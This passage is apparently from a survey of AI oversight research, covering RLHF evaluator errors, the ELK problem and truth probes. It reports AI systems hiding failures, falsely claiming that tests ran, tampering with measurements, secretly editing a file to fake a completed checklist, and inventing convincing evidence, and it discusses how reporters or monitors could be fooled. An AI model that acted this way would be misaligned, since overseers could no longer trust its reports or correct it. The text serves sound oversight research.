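A hidden failure is worth −5 and an honest stop is worth 1. The evaluator can't tell them apart and considers them equally likely, so it rates a hidden failure at −2. It correctly rates a logged failure at −4. Training therefore favours hiding errors as long as the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is less than five times as likely as an honest stop. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the AI's performance looks better to the evaluator and the evaluator overestimates it more.

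A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose installing CUDA works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log showing only the driver installation hides a failed CUDA attempt. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and trying CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, so the AI should stop. But the evaluator values stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5 on average, so training favours the attempt, which will probably fail but shows that the AI is not hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time for next steps.

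They prove that if RLHF picks a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures compared with any truly best policy that RLHF rejects. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The chosen policy looks better than the rejected one but is worse, so this difference is larger for the chosen policy. Its overestimate must therefore be larger, its underestimate smaller, or both.

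The evaluator's belief stays fixed while training changes the AI, whereas Milgrom's buyer understood the salesman's incentives and drew the right conclusion from his silence. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value would agree on average if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaves, but they consider these conditions unrealistic.

### When feedback still reveals the true values

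Suppose developers know the evaluator's belief exactly and account for it when interpreting the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback then determines the value of every sequence, up to an irrelevant constant, unless a different set of rewards would look the same to the evaluator on every observation. The true values are recoverable exactly when ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}, where ker B contains the changes in value that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs and im Γ contains the changes that some rewards for individual steps could produce.

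The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI discarded error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback shows only that their average value is 10. Both could be worth 10, but success with discarded messages could also be worth 110 and ordinary success −90. A learner that chose the second pair of values would train the AI to discard error messages, and more comparisons would never correct this error.

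The smallest example they found in which the correction works has a start, an end and three places, A, B and C. The AI has three steps. It can stop immediately or visit one of the places first, and from A or B it can go on to C. The evaluator recognises B and C, but sees a blank screen both when the AI is at A and when it has stopped. Suppose each step after stopping is worth 1, A is worth −10, and B and C are worth 0. An evaluator who sees three blanks thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped immediately or went to A.

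| The AI's plan | True value | The evaluator sees | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 3 | Blank, blank, blank | −2.5 |
| A, then stop | −8 | Blank, blank, blank | −2.5 |
| A, then C | −9 | Blank, C, blank | −9 |
| B, then C | 1 | B, C, blank | 1 |
| B, then stop | 2 | B, blank, blank | 2 |
| C, then stop | 2 | C, blank, blank | 2 |

Standard RLHF would choose one of the plans worth 2, because the best plan looks bad. A learner that knows the evaluator's belief can work out the true values:

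1. "A, then C" and "B, then C" differ only in the first step, so A is worth 10 less than B.
2. "C, then stop" has one more stopped step than "B, then C" and no visit to B, so a stopped step is worth 1 more than B.
3. A stopped step is therefore worth 11 more than A, and "stop at once" is worth 11 more than "A, then stop".
4. The evaluator's even mixture of these two plans is worth −2.5, so they must be worth 3 and −8.

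This works because A also appears in a plan where the evaluator can tell that the AI went to A. In the CUDA example, the evaluator never sees anything that distinguishes the two kinds of success.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four versions of their installation examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected learner found it in three of the four. They attribute one of those three to luck, since their theory did not determine the answer in that case. They also prove that when the true values are recoverable, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the recovered values.

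Writing the belief down is the harder problem, since B needs a probability for every possible sequence of events after every possible observation. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as "the robot is holding the ball". In the early experiment that motivates their work, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball and approved. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could credit the approval to grasping and train the hand to grasp the ball.

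In this model, each feature has a true strength and a strength the evaluator believes it has. An informational or computational gap can make the two differ, and the same mathematics covers both cases. Lang and Forré prove that the true values are recoverable if, in particular, the evaluator's beliefs across all observations linearly span the feature combinations that can occur. The developers' model may be richer than the evaluator's real one, as long as it can represent the real one. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from an existing large AI model. Their results are theoretical, so it is still unclear whether anyone can build a good enough model of a real evaluator.

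### Hidden observations without bad motives

If a developer penalised an AI whenever it hid something, this would sometimes penalise an AI that wants exactly what the human wants, as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows. In the paper's games, the AI and the human share one reward, which only the human knows, and each sees only part of the situation. An action *interferes* if it gives the human less information than another action that otherwise has the same effects.

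They found three reasons why a well-meaning assistant might interfere:

- It may need to pass on something it knows. Suppose it has found that one of two programs won't run on a user's computer, and the only thing it can do is edit a list of reviews. If she knows its habits, deleting that program's reviews tells her more than leaving them up.
- It may want to learn her preferences from what she does with less information, if she simply picks whatever pays best at once. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants.
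- She may make more mistakes with complete information than with an easier choice.

If the human knows the assistant's policy, interference makes her less certain but doesn't give her systematically false beliefs, so Emmons and colleagues don't call it deception. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, though individual actions may. An evaluator who notices that a log entry is missing therefore can't tell from that alone whether the AI meant to mislead.

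### Faked measurements

Developers often add more measurements when a person can't see the outcome. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where an AI can make all the measurements look good without achieving the outcome, for example by altering the tests on its own code. The paper introduces four datasets, each with several measurements per example. In the *trusted* part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* part includes some fakes, where every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad. The task is to tell real successes from fakes without any true labels for the untrusted part.

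| Examples | Measurements | How a fake arises | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs in which a robber may take a diamond from a vault | Three printouts describing the vault | Code substitutes a similar object or alters the printouts | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor, as predicted by GPT-4 | The AI plans to fool the auditor, for example with a forged bank website | One method did best but was far from perfect |
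| Texts rewritten according to a list of conditions | Three questions about the rewritten text | Another condition causes similar changes | The same method beat the baselines clearly but fell short of the ceiling |
| Short functions with tests | Whether each test passes | A wrong function passes every test it gets | No method closed much of the gap |

The ceiling was a model trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the four methods came close to this ceiling on the diamond programs, and in another that they did not.

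All the methods began with a language model trained to predict the measurements. If the model correctly predicts a faked reading, its internal state may represent that the reading is fake. The method that did best on the stories and the texts trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the internal state as input, to recognise cases in which the measurements conflict, since these often come from incomplete tampering. Another probe learned to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes would look more unusual than real successes.

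Roger and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so guessing scores 50%. On the stories, some simple baselines scored well below that because they systematically preferred fakes. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data, and no AI learned to tamper. They note that a method that succeeds on the diamond programs might rely on patterns that real tampering doesn't have.

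### Evaluators who have everything but time

People can give misleading feedback even when nothing is hidden. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the QuALITY reading questions and on programming problems. The 35 readers had the whole passage, about 5,000 tokens long, and three minutes per question. The ten student programmers had ten minutes per problem, saw both the problem and the AI's program, and could run the program on their own test cases. Each group judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF.

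For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate study and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
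|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF made the models' answers barely more correct. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote.

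This gap is computational by the unlimited-time test. The correct reading answers came from people who read the same passages without a time limit, and the faulty programs failed tests that an evaluator could have written. More time would not help the evaluator with the CUDA log, because a hidden failure and an honest stop leave identical text. The approval figures look the same in both cases, rising while correctness stays flat.

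Two changes to the experiment would separate the computational gap from the informational one. Giving evaluators more time should reduce their errors if the gap is computational, and showing them the hidden part of the record should do so if it is informational. Wen and colleagues kept their time limits fixed. Both gaps can also affect the same real feedback. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't read the stories, so the first reward model probably learned from people who lacked facts, even though the people who tested the result had the full text.

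Wen and colleagues also tried a probe as a defence. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting faulty programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them when given a trigger. An improved version of that approach did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model. Methods that detect tampering planted by researchers, as in the 2023 benchmark, may therefore fail on errors that arise from ordinary training.

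### Agents that report work they did not do

AI agents now do much of their work out of the user's sight, running commands and editing files before they summarise the result. The user often rates only the summary. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for o1, which showed that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or omitted important information. Lang and Forré describe a 2024 experiment in which a language model secretly edited a file to make a simulated evaluator believe the model had completed a checklist.

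Suppose an agent skips the tests on a program. Users give a score of 1 to a report that all tests passed, and 0.3 to an admission that the agent didn't run them. If nobody checks, training favours the false report. Now suppose the developers check a fraction f of reports against a complete record of the commands the agent ran, and give a score of −1 to each false report they catch. False reports then score (1 − f) − f on average, which is below 0.3 when f is more than 35%. If the score for a caught false report is −6 instead, checking just over 10% is enough.

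An overseer who wants to rely on both the agent's program and its report needs to rerun the original tests from a copy the agent can't edit, and needs a record of the agent's test runs that the agent can't forge. If the overseer only reruns the tests, and the agent's programs are right 90% of the time, the rerun will agree with 90% of the agent's false claims to have run the tests and passed. Rewarding that agreement still teaches the agent to claim tests it never ran. If the overseer only checks the record, an agent that weakened the tests beforehand will have a genuine record of a meaningless pass.

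### Telling the model who is judging it

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose a method intended to keep an AI trained on flawed feedback from learning the flaws as its goal. Developers add a short description of the evaluator to every training example, then at deployment replace it with a description of a better evaluator than any used in training. The hope is that the model learns to fit its answers to the evaluator described, and so behaves better when the description changes.

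In one experiment by Harris and colleagues, a user answered a one-digit addition problem and the model had to say whether the answer was right. The model was rewarded to varying degrees for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. The model was trained with labels from 33% to 100% and tested with a label of 0%. The researchers compared this with training without labels and training with randomly shuffled labels.

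| Condition | Wrong answers the model accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine training runs that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to use the labels and three didn't, so the results vary widely, with standard deviations of about 16 points for wrong answers accepted and 19 for accuracy.

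In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for "unbiased" ones. The model was even-handed on 64.8% of paired questions, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels and 49.4% when trained with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels undid only part of the harm from the slanted data, although the original model also refused more often. The researchers treat the scores as directional because a Claude model wrote the training articles and a related Claude model graded the results.

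Harris and colleagues argue that it is easier to describe how feedback is flawed than to give flawless feedback. That seems right for many informational gaps, since a developer usually knows that the evaluator saw only the log, even without knowing what the log left out. But neither experiment hid any facts from the evaluator, and the developers chose the flaws. Harris and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might not take seriously a description of an evaluator who could never exist, and it may be impossible for an evaluator to see everything an agent does. Even a model that accepts the description might only produce what it expects such an evaluator to approve, much as a human simulator reports what a person would believe.

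## Training an AI to report what it knows

Developers who can't show an evaluator everything could instead train the AI to answer questions about what the evaluator missed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. A *latent variable* is a feature of the world that a given party doesn't observe directly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report accurately what it has worked out about features that its questioners can't see.

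### The SmartVault

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI operates it for her.

1. A model called the *predictor* takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
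2. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

The owner can't follow most of these sequences, so she relies on the video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets a high score, and so does a plan that lets a thief take it while the camera repeats an old picture. If the best real defence has a 95% chance of keeping a diamond on the screen and freezing the picture has a 99% chance, the search will select the plan that freezes the picture.

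The predictor could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft unless its calculation represented the frozen picture, so the AI has the information the owner needs. If she could ask it whether the camera shows what is really in the room, and trust the answer, she could reject every plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

The predictor may not represent everything its overseer cares about. Once the camera's picture is frozen, later pictures look the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond, so a model that only predicts pictures gains little accuracy by working out whether he did. Asking it about the camera may therefore be more useful than asking about the diamond.

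### More sensors

Christiano and colleagues agree that installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they give two reasons not to rely on them. First, the sensors may fail against a very capable AI with a complicated plan, and nobody can be sure in advance that they won't. Second, a world in which people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI is dangerous and unstable, because the AI's search will keep finding plans that fool the latest ones. Sending a guard to look doesn't solve the problem, because in the worst case they consider, the AI disables the guard and writes his report.

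In the delivery example, complaints from 90 customers gave the overseer strong evidence because the AI couldn't influence them, whereas the SmartVault's search favours plans that influence the evidence. For today's systems, extra sensors may still be the better use of effort, since Christiano and colleagues' objections are mainly about AI that can outwit whoever designed the sensors.

### Two reporters that fit the same training data

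The starting proposal is to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. To train it, developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including crude attempts at tampering. People then answer the questions they are sure about, and the reporter is trained on those answers. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

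Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the description that fits.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

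The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", assuming that the predictor represents what really happened.

| When | What happens | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody enters, and the camera shows the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | A thief carries the diamond off in full view | No | No | No |
| Training | A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, and the tape is visible | No | No | No |
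| Later | A thief leaves a perfect copy in its place | No | No | Yes |
| Later | The camera repeats an old picture because of a flaw nobody knows about | No | No | Yes |
| Later | A hidden fault makes the pedestal look empty | Yes | Yes | No |

1. In training, people know what happened, so each label matches both the truth and what a person watching would believe.
2. The direct translator reports the truth and the human simulator reports the belief, so both match every label.
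3. Training changes a reporter to bring its answers closer to the labels. Both reporters already match them perfectly, so the labels give no reason to prefer either.
4. When a stronger AI does something that people can't detect, the truth and the belief differ, and so do the two reporters' answers.

Developers who see only the training answers therefore have an informational gap about their own system. The answers are the same whichever reporter they have, so the total variation distance is 0 and, by the two-worlds bound, they can do no better than chance at telling which one it is.

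Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel one of 1,000 cases because the video fooled them, the human simulator copies the mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 999. Christiano and colleagues suggest counting an answer as wrong only when people are confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how the labellers might have been fooled. They mostly set this problem aside, because training could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels.

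### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a *builder*, who proposes a way of training the reporter, and a *breaker*, who describes a possible case in which that training would fail. The breaker has to show that the AI understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. One such case, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the proposal.

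Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. The camera might have 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator uses flaw 9, while a viewer checks for flaws 7, 12 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this viewer gets the label wrong, so training would discourage that imitation.

The breaker replies that training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for all 100 flaws, and that this reporter would match every label. The original viewer lacked only time, so imitating a more thorough viewer closes the computational gap. But this imitation doesn't help if a stronger AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The video, the actions and everything people know would then be consistent with both a safe diamond and a stolen one, so the gap is informational.

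People could learn new facts with the help of AI assistants that propose hypotheses and run experiments. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that methods such as debate make these assistants honest. Even then, they argue, *gradient descent* might find useful patterns with far less computation than science needs to discover and explain them. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. They compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which could take much more computation to train.

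They want a method that uses only slightly more computing than training the AI without it, because otherwise some developers will be tempted to skip it. With so little extra computing, people might never learn the fact about transistors. But the predictor learned it from its own training data, so an overseer with the same data and unlimited time could, in principle, learn it too. If an overseer has those data and still doesn't know the fact, the reason is a shortage of computing.

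The builder next proposes using gradient descent to find the change to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the videos. People would then adopt the improved picture and use it to label harder cases. But the picture that predicts best might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief". Christiano and colleagues call this a mismatch of *ontologies*, the sets of concepts that the AI and people use to describe the world.

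Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the complete program for a simulation of our universe. People would have all the facts but would still need to work out which parts of the program correspond to the things they care about. The researchers think this might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. If so, this gap is also computational. However, they have no general account of how people would recognise the right match, and they couldn't say whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

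### Making the human simulator harder to learn

If the labels can't distinguish between the two reporters, developers can try to penalise features that the human simulator is more likely to have. Christiano and colleagues consider five such penalties and describe how training might still produce the human simulator under each one.

| Penalise reporters that | Why this should hurt the human simulator | How it might survive |
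|---|---|---|
| Are complicated | It has to contain a whole model of how people reason | The translator may become more complicated as the predictor grows |
| Use a lot of computing | It has to reason as a person would, while the translator reuses the predictor's work | Human reasoning may be easy to reproduce in the training cases |
| Use results from late in the predictor's calculation | It needs the finished video | It may be clear early on what people will believe |
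| Would work with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | It can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Give answers that don't fit together across cases | It may report tampering in one case and deny it in another that is almost identical | It may learn to keep its answers consistent |

The first penalty fails because the human simulator's size depends on how people reason, not on the predictor's size. Suppose the simulator needs 10 million parameters and the translator needs 1% as many as the predictor has. The translator is then simpler only if the predictor has fewer than a billion parameters.

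Penalising computing time is more promising. If the training cases required people to solve hard problems, the penalty would favour the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But very hard problems may not help. If the answer depends on decoding an encrypted message, for example, the predictor can't work it out either, and both reporters fail.

The third penalty fails if a thief freezes the camera's picture and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the picture is frozen, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether he will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could then say "safe".

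The consistency penalty resembles cross-examination, which makes debate more powerful in theory. The reporter isn't told which other cases people will compare with its answer, so it might need a lot of computation to keep a false story consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false but consistent story always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks would establish the truth. They call their argument that a reporter could find such a story with little computation "very far from watertight".

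All five penalties depend on honesty being easier for the reporter than simulation, or harder to fake, so their success depends on how difficult each strategy is for the reporter, not on which facts people have. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution to the worst case exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes went to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples published by then. The center then described a new counterexample to each of the main winning approaches.

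| Proposal | The center's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | The reporter can hide a code in answers that people can't check |
| Require similar internal states to produce similar answers | The predictor may store facts as sentences, so that adding "not" reverses the meaning |
| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter uses | Working out what people will believe may take less of it than working out the truth |
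| Compress the state before the reporter sees it | The best compression may be a summary of what a person would believe |
| Change the state to alter one answer, and check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter can detect the change and simulate a person's answers about the imagined case |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may add a completely new way of predicting, for which simulation is easier to learn |

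In the example supporting the second proposal, a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. This takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, too fast to show up on the video. The theft is almost the same as in the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator abruptly switches to answering that the diamond is safe. The center objects that the predictor's internal state may not change smoothly when the world does.

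Another group of proposals would train the model on labels from a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it extrapolates to a perfect one. The center objects that the model might learn to imitate a judge who is better than any in training but still makes mistakes. Numbering the judges would discourage this, but the model would then have to extrapolate to a number not used in training, and the center expects it to do this badly.

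This objection also applies to evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues designed to draw out a model's latent knowledge of an ideal evaluator. But the method reduced errors on average in their arithmetic experiment, so the center's worst case does not always happen, at least in a simple task where the evaluator's flaw varied along a single scale.

### Honest answers and true answers

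Christiano and colleagues did not formally define what an AI knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) offer a formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs whose arrows show which variables influence others, what information the AI has when it answers, and what its reward depends on.

A variable is *observable* for a party if that party has direct access to it when making a decision, and *latent* otherwise. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the developers also see. Nobody measures sunshine, so it is latent for both. The AI may be able to infer it from the other measurements, but the developers can't make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining. In eliciting latent knowledge, the variable must be latent for the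 people asking, but it need not be latent for the AI.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish *truthful* answers, which are correct, from *honest* ones, which give the AI's best guess. If the AI observes o and its own model of the world assigns probabilities Pr_A, the answer y to a question about Y is honest when

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′.

A football referee can make an honest call that is wrong. He may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time but wrong in this case, or he may reject an accurate report because he wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes.

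Developers usually can't see an AI's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers when they know the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an AI is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the answer, its policy is honest exactly when its answers are true. Such an AI must have an accurate model of the world, so its best guess is correct.

This result holds for almost all situations in which the AI makes a single decision, the best decision depends on the circumstances, and the decision affects only the reward. The SmartVault may not meet the last condition, because the answer "the diamond is gone" might lead the owner to call the police.

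Economists have long known how to pay forecasters so that honest predictions earn the most, but those methods work only if the outcome becomes known. Friedl and colleagues also point out that such schemes reward each answer as it is given. Developers want an AI that stays honest after training, when nobody may be rewarding or checking it.

### Two theorems about feedback

Suppose an *evaluator* rewards the AI for giving the answer the evaluator thinks most likely. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that always gives this answer an *evaluation simulator*. The term extends the idea of a human simulator to evaluators that may not be human.

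Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning cases where the AI's best guess at the truth differs from its best guess at what the evaluator will say. If labellers press the wrong button at random in 1% of cases, the AI can't predict when, so honest answers still score best. But if they always mistake glass copies for diamonds, the AI can learn this, and "the diamond is there" becomes the highest-scoring answer about a glass copy. According to the theorem, every AI that earns the highest possible reward under such feedback is dishonest, because it has to repeat the evaluator's mistakes. The theorem relies on the same conditions as the result about truthful answers.

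Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training, and it has three conditions:

- The reward is for matching the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in the training situations but wrong in at least one situation outside them.
- The training method is *indifferent* between AIs that perform perfectly in the training situations, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

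Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. The proof formalises the argument about the two reporters:

1. Take one goal that rewards the AI's best guess at the truth and another that rewards agreement with the evaluator.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. An AI that pursues agreement everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method may produce it.
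4. Where the evaluator is wrong, this AI gives the evaluator's answer, although its own best guess is different.

The theorem still applies after adding more training cases, as long as training leaves out some situation where the evaluator would make a mistake. Training on that situation with the evaluator's mistaken label would instead lead to the problem in Theorem 5.1, if the mistake is learnable.

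### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 relies heavily on the indifference condition. If, as far as anyone knows, a training method might produce either kind of AI, nobody can be certain that it will produce the honest one. The theorem therefore makes the 2021 argument precise but gives no new evidence that real training fails. Gradient descent may well be more likely to produce some models than others that fit the data equally well, and the penalties on complexity and computing time are attempts to use or strengthen such tendencies.

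The result also covers only methods that judge an AI by its behaviour. Developers can examine the model's internal state too, for example with probes.

Friedl and colleagues set aside two difficulties that worried Christiano and colleagues. They assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which rules out a mismatch of concepts, and that every party makes the best possible use of its model of the world, which rules out limits on computation. Their theorems therefore apply to evaluators who lack facts or have a poorer model of the world, but not to evaluators who lack the time to think a problem through.

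The theorem would hold whether training produced an evaluation simulator in one run in a million or in almost all of them. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening. Chance may also affect the result, as it did across Harris and colleagues' training runs.

The probability that a reporter is a direct translator matters because developers can train several reporters. Christiano and colleagues advise training many with different data and penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. If each reporter independently had a 30% chance of being a direct translator, ten reporters would include at least one about 97% of the time. But reporters that learn from similar labels by similar methods may all become human simulators, in which case training more of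 them would not help. The advice also assumes that no reporter has learned to raise false alarms, since one that did could block every plan.

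## Reading knowledge from a model's internal states

Developers who can't tell from an AI's answers whether it is honest can look inside it. The developer of a language model has its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and can record its *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing a particular text. If the AI has worked out that the bridge is closed, some pattern in the activations represents the closure. The developer has the data but lacks a way to interpret them.

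This changes the result of the unlimited-time test, because the overseer can now see the whole calculation behind each answer. The direct translator and the human simulator may give identical answers in training, but they calculate them differently, so a developer with unlimited time could in principle tell them apart. The gap in knowing what the AI has worked out therefore becomes computational for the developer, but stays informational for a customer who uses the same AI over the internet and sees only its answers.

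Even perfect interpretation would recover only what the AI believes. An AI that read a mistaken closure notice will represent the bridge as closed, and one that read no notice will contain no information about the closure. The AI may also have worked out something other than what the overseer wants to know, like the predictor that represents the frozen camera but not the diamond.

### How a probe works

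The simplest tool for interpreting activations is a probe, like those that Roger and colleagues used to look for faked measurements. A truth probe takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. They run the model on each statement and record its activation h, a list of several thousand numbers, at one layer of the network.
3. They choose a list of coefficients w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
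4. For a statement that nobody can label, they record its activation and apply the same formula.

Researchers usually score a probe with AUROC, the ranking measure that Roger and colleagues used. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. The main risk is in the fourth step, because the labelled statements may differ from the others in ways that matter.

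### Finding the truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They complete each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and fit a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The fitting minimises

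(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. The two terms sum to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested the probe on ten sets of questions with known answers. It was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used the known answers to choose.

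Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula doesn't single out truth. If h is 1 for questions that have some yes-or-no feature and 0 for those that don't, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms 0, so it fits perfectly whatever the feature is.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether fitting would find them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging the reviews was 50%, the same as guessing, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. This result is more worrying for oversight, because a probe meant to read the model's knowledge had found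 what somebody else believed. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty.

### Models that make mistakes on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly. They made 96 models from 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. In the addition set, a model answering for Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 32 + 45 = 77 and accepts 32 + 45 = 87.

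In the main test, the researchers, who knew every right answer, fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The floor was the AUROC of a probe that learned Bob's answers, 0.53, and the ceiling was that of a probe fitted with the right answers to hard questions in Alice's prompts, 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from floor to ceiling. When the questions were no harder than those used for fitting, the figure was 89%.

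| Probe | Questions used for fitting | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| Burns and colleagues' method | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Burns and colleagues' method | All, without labels | 15% |

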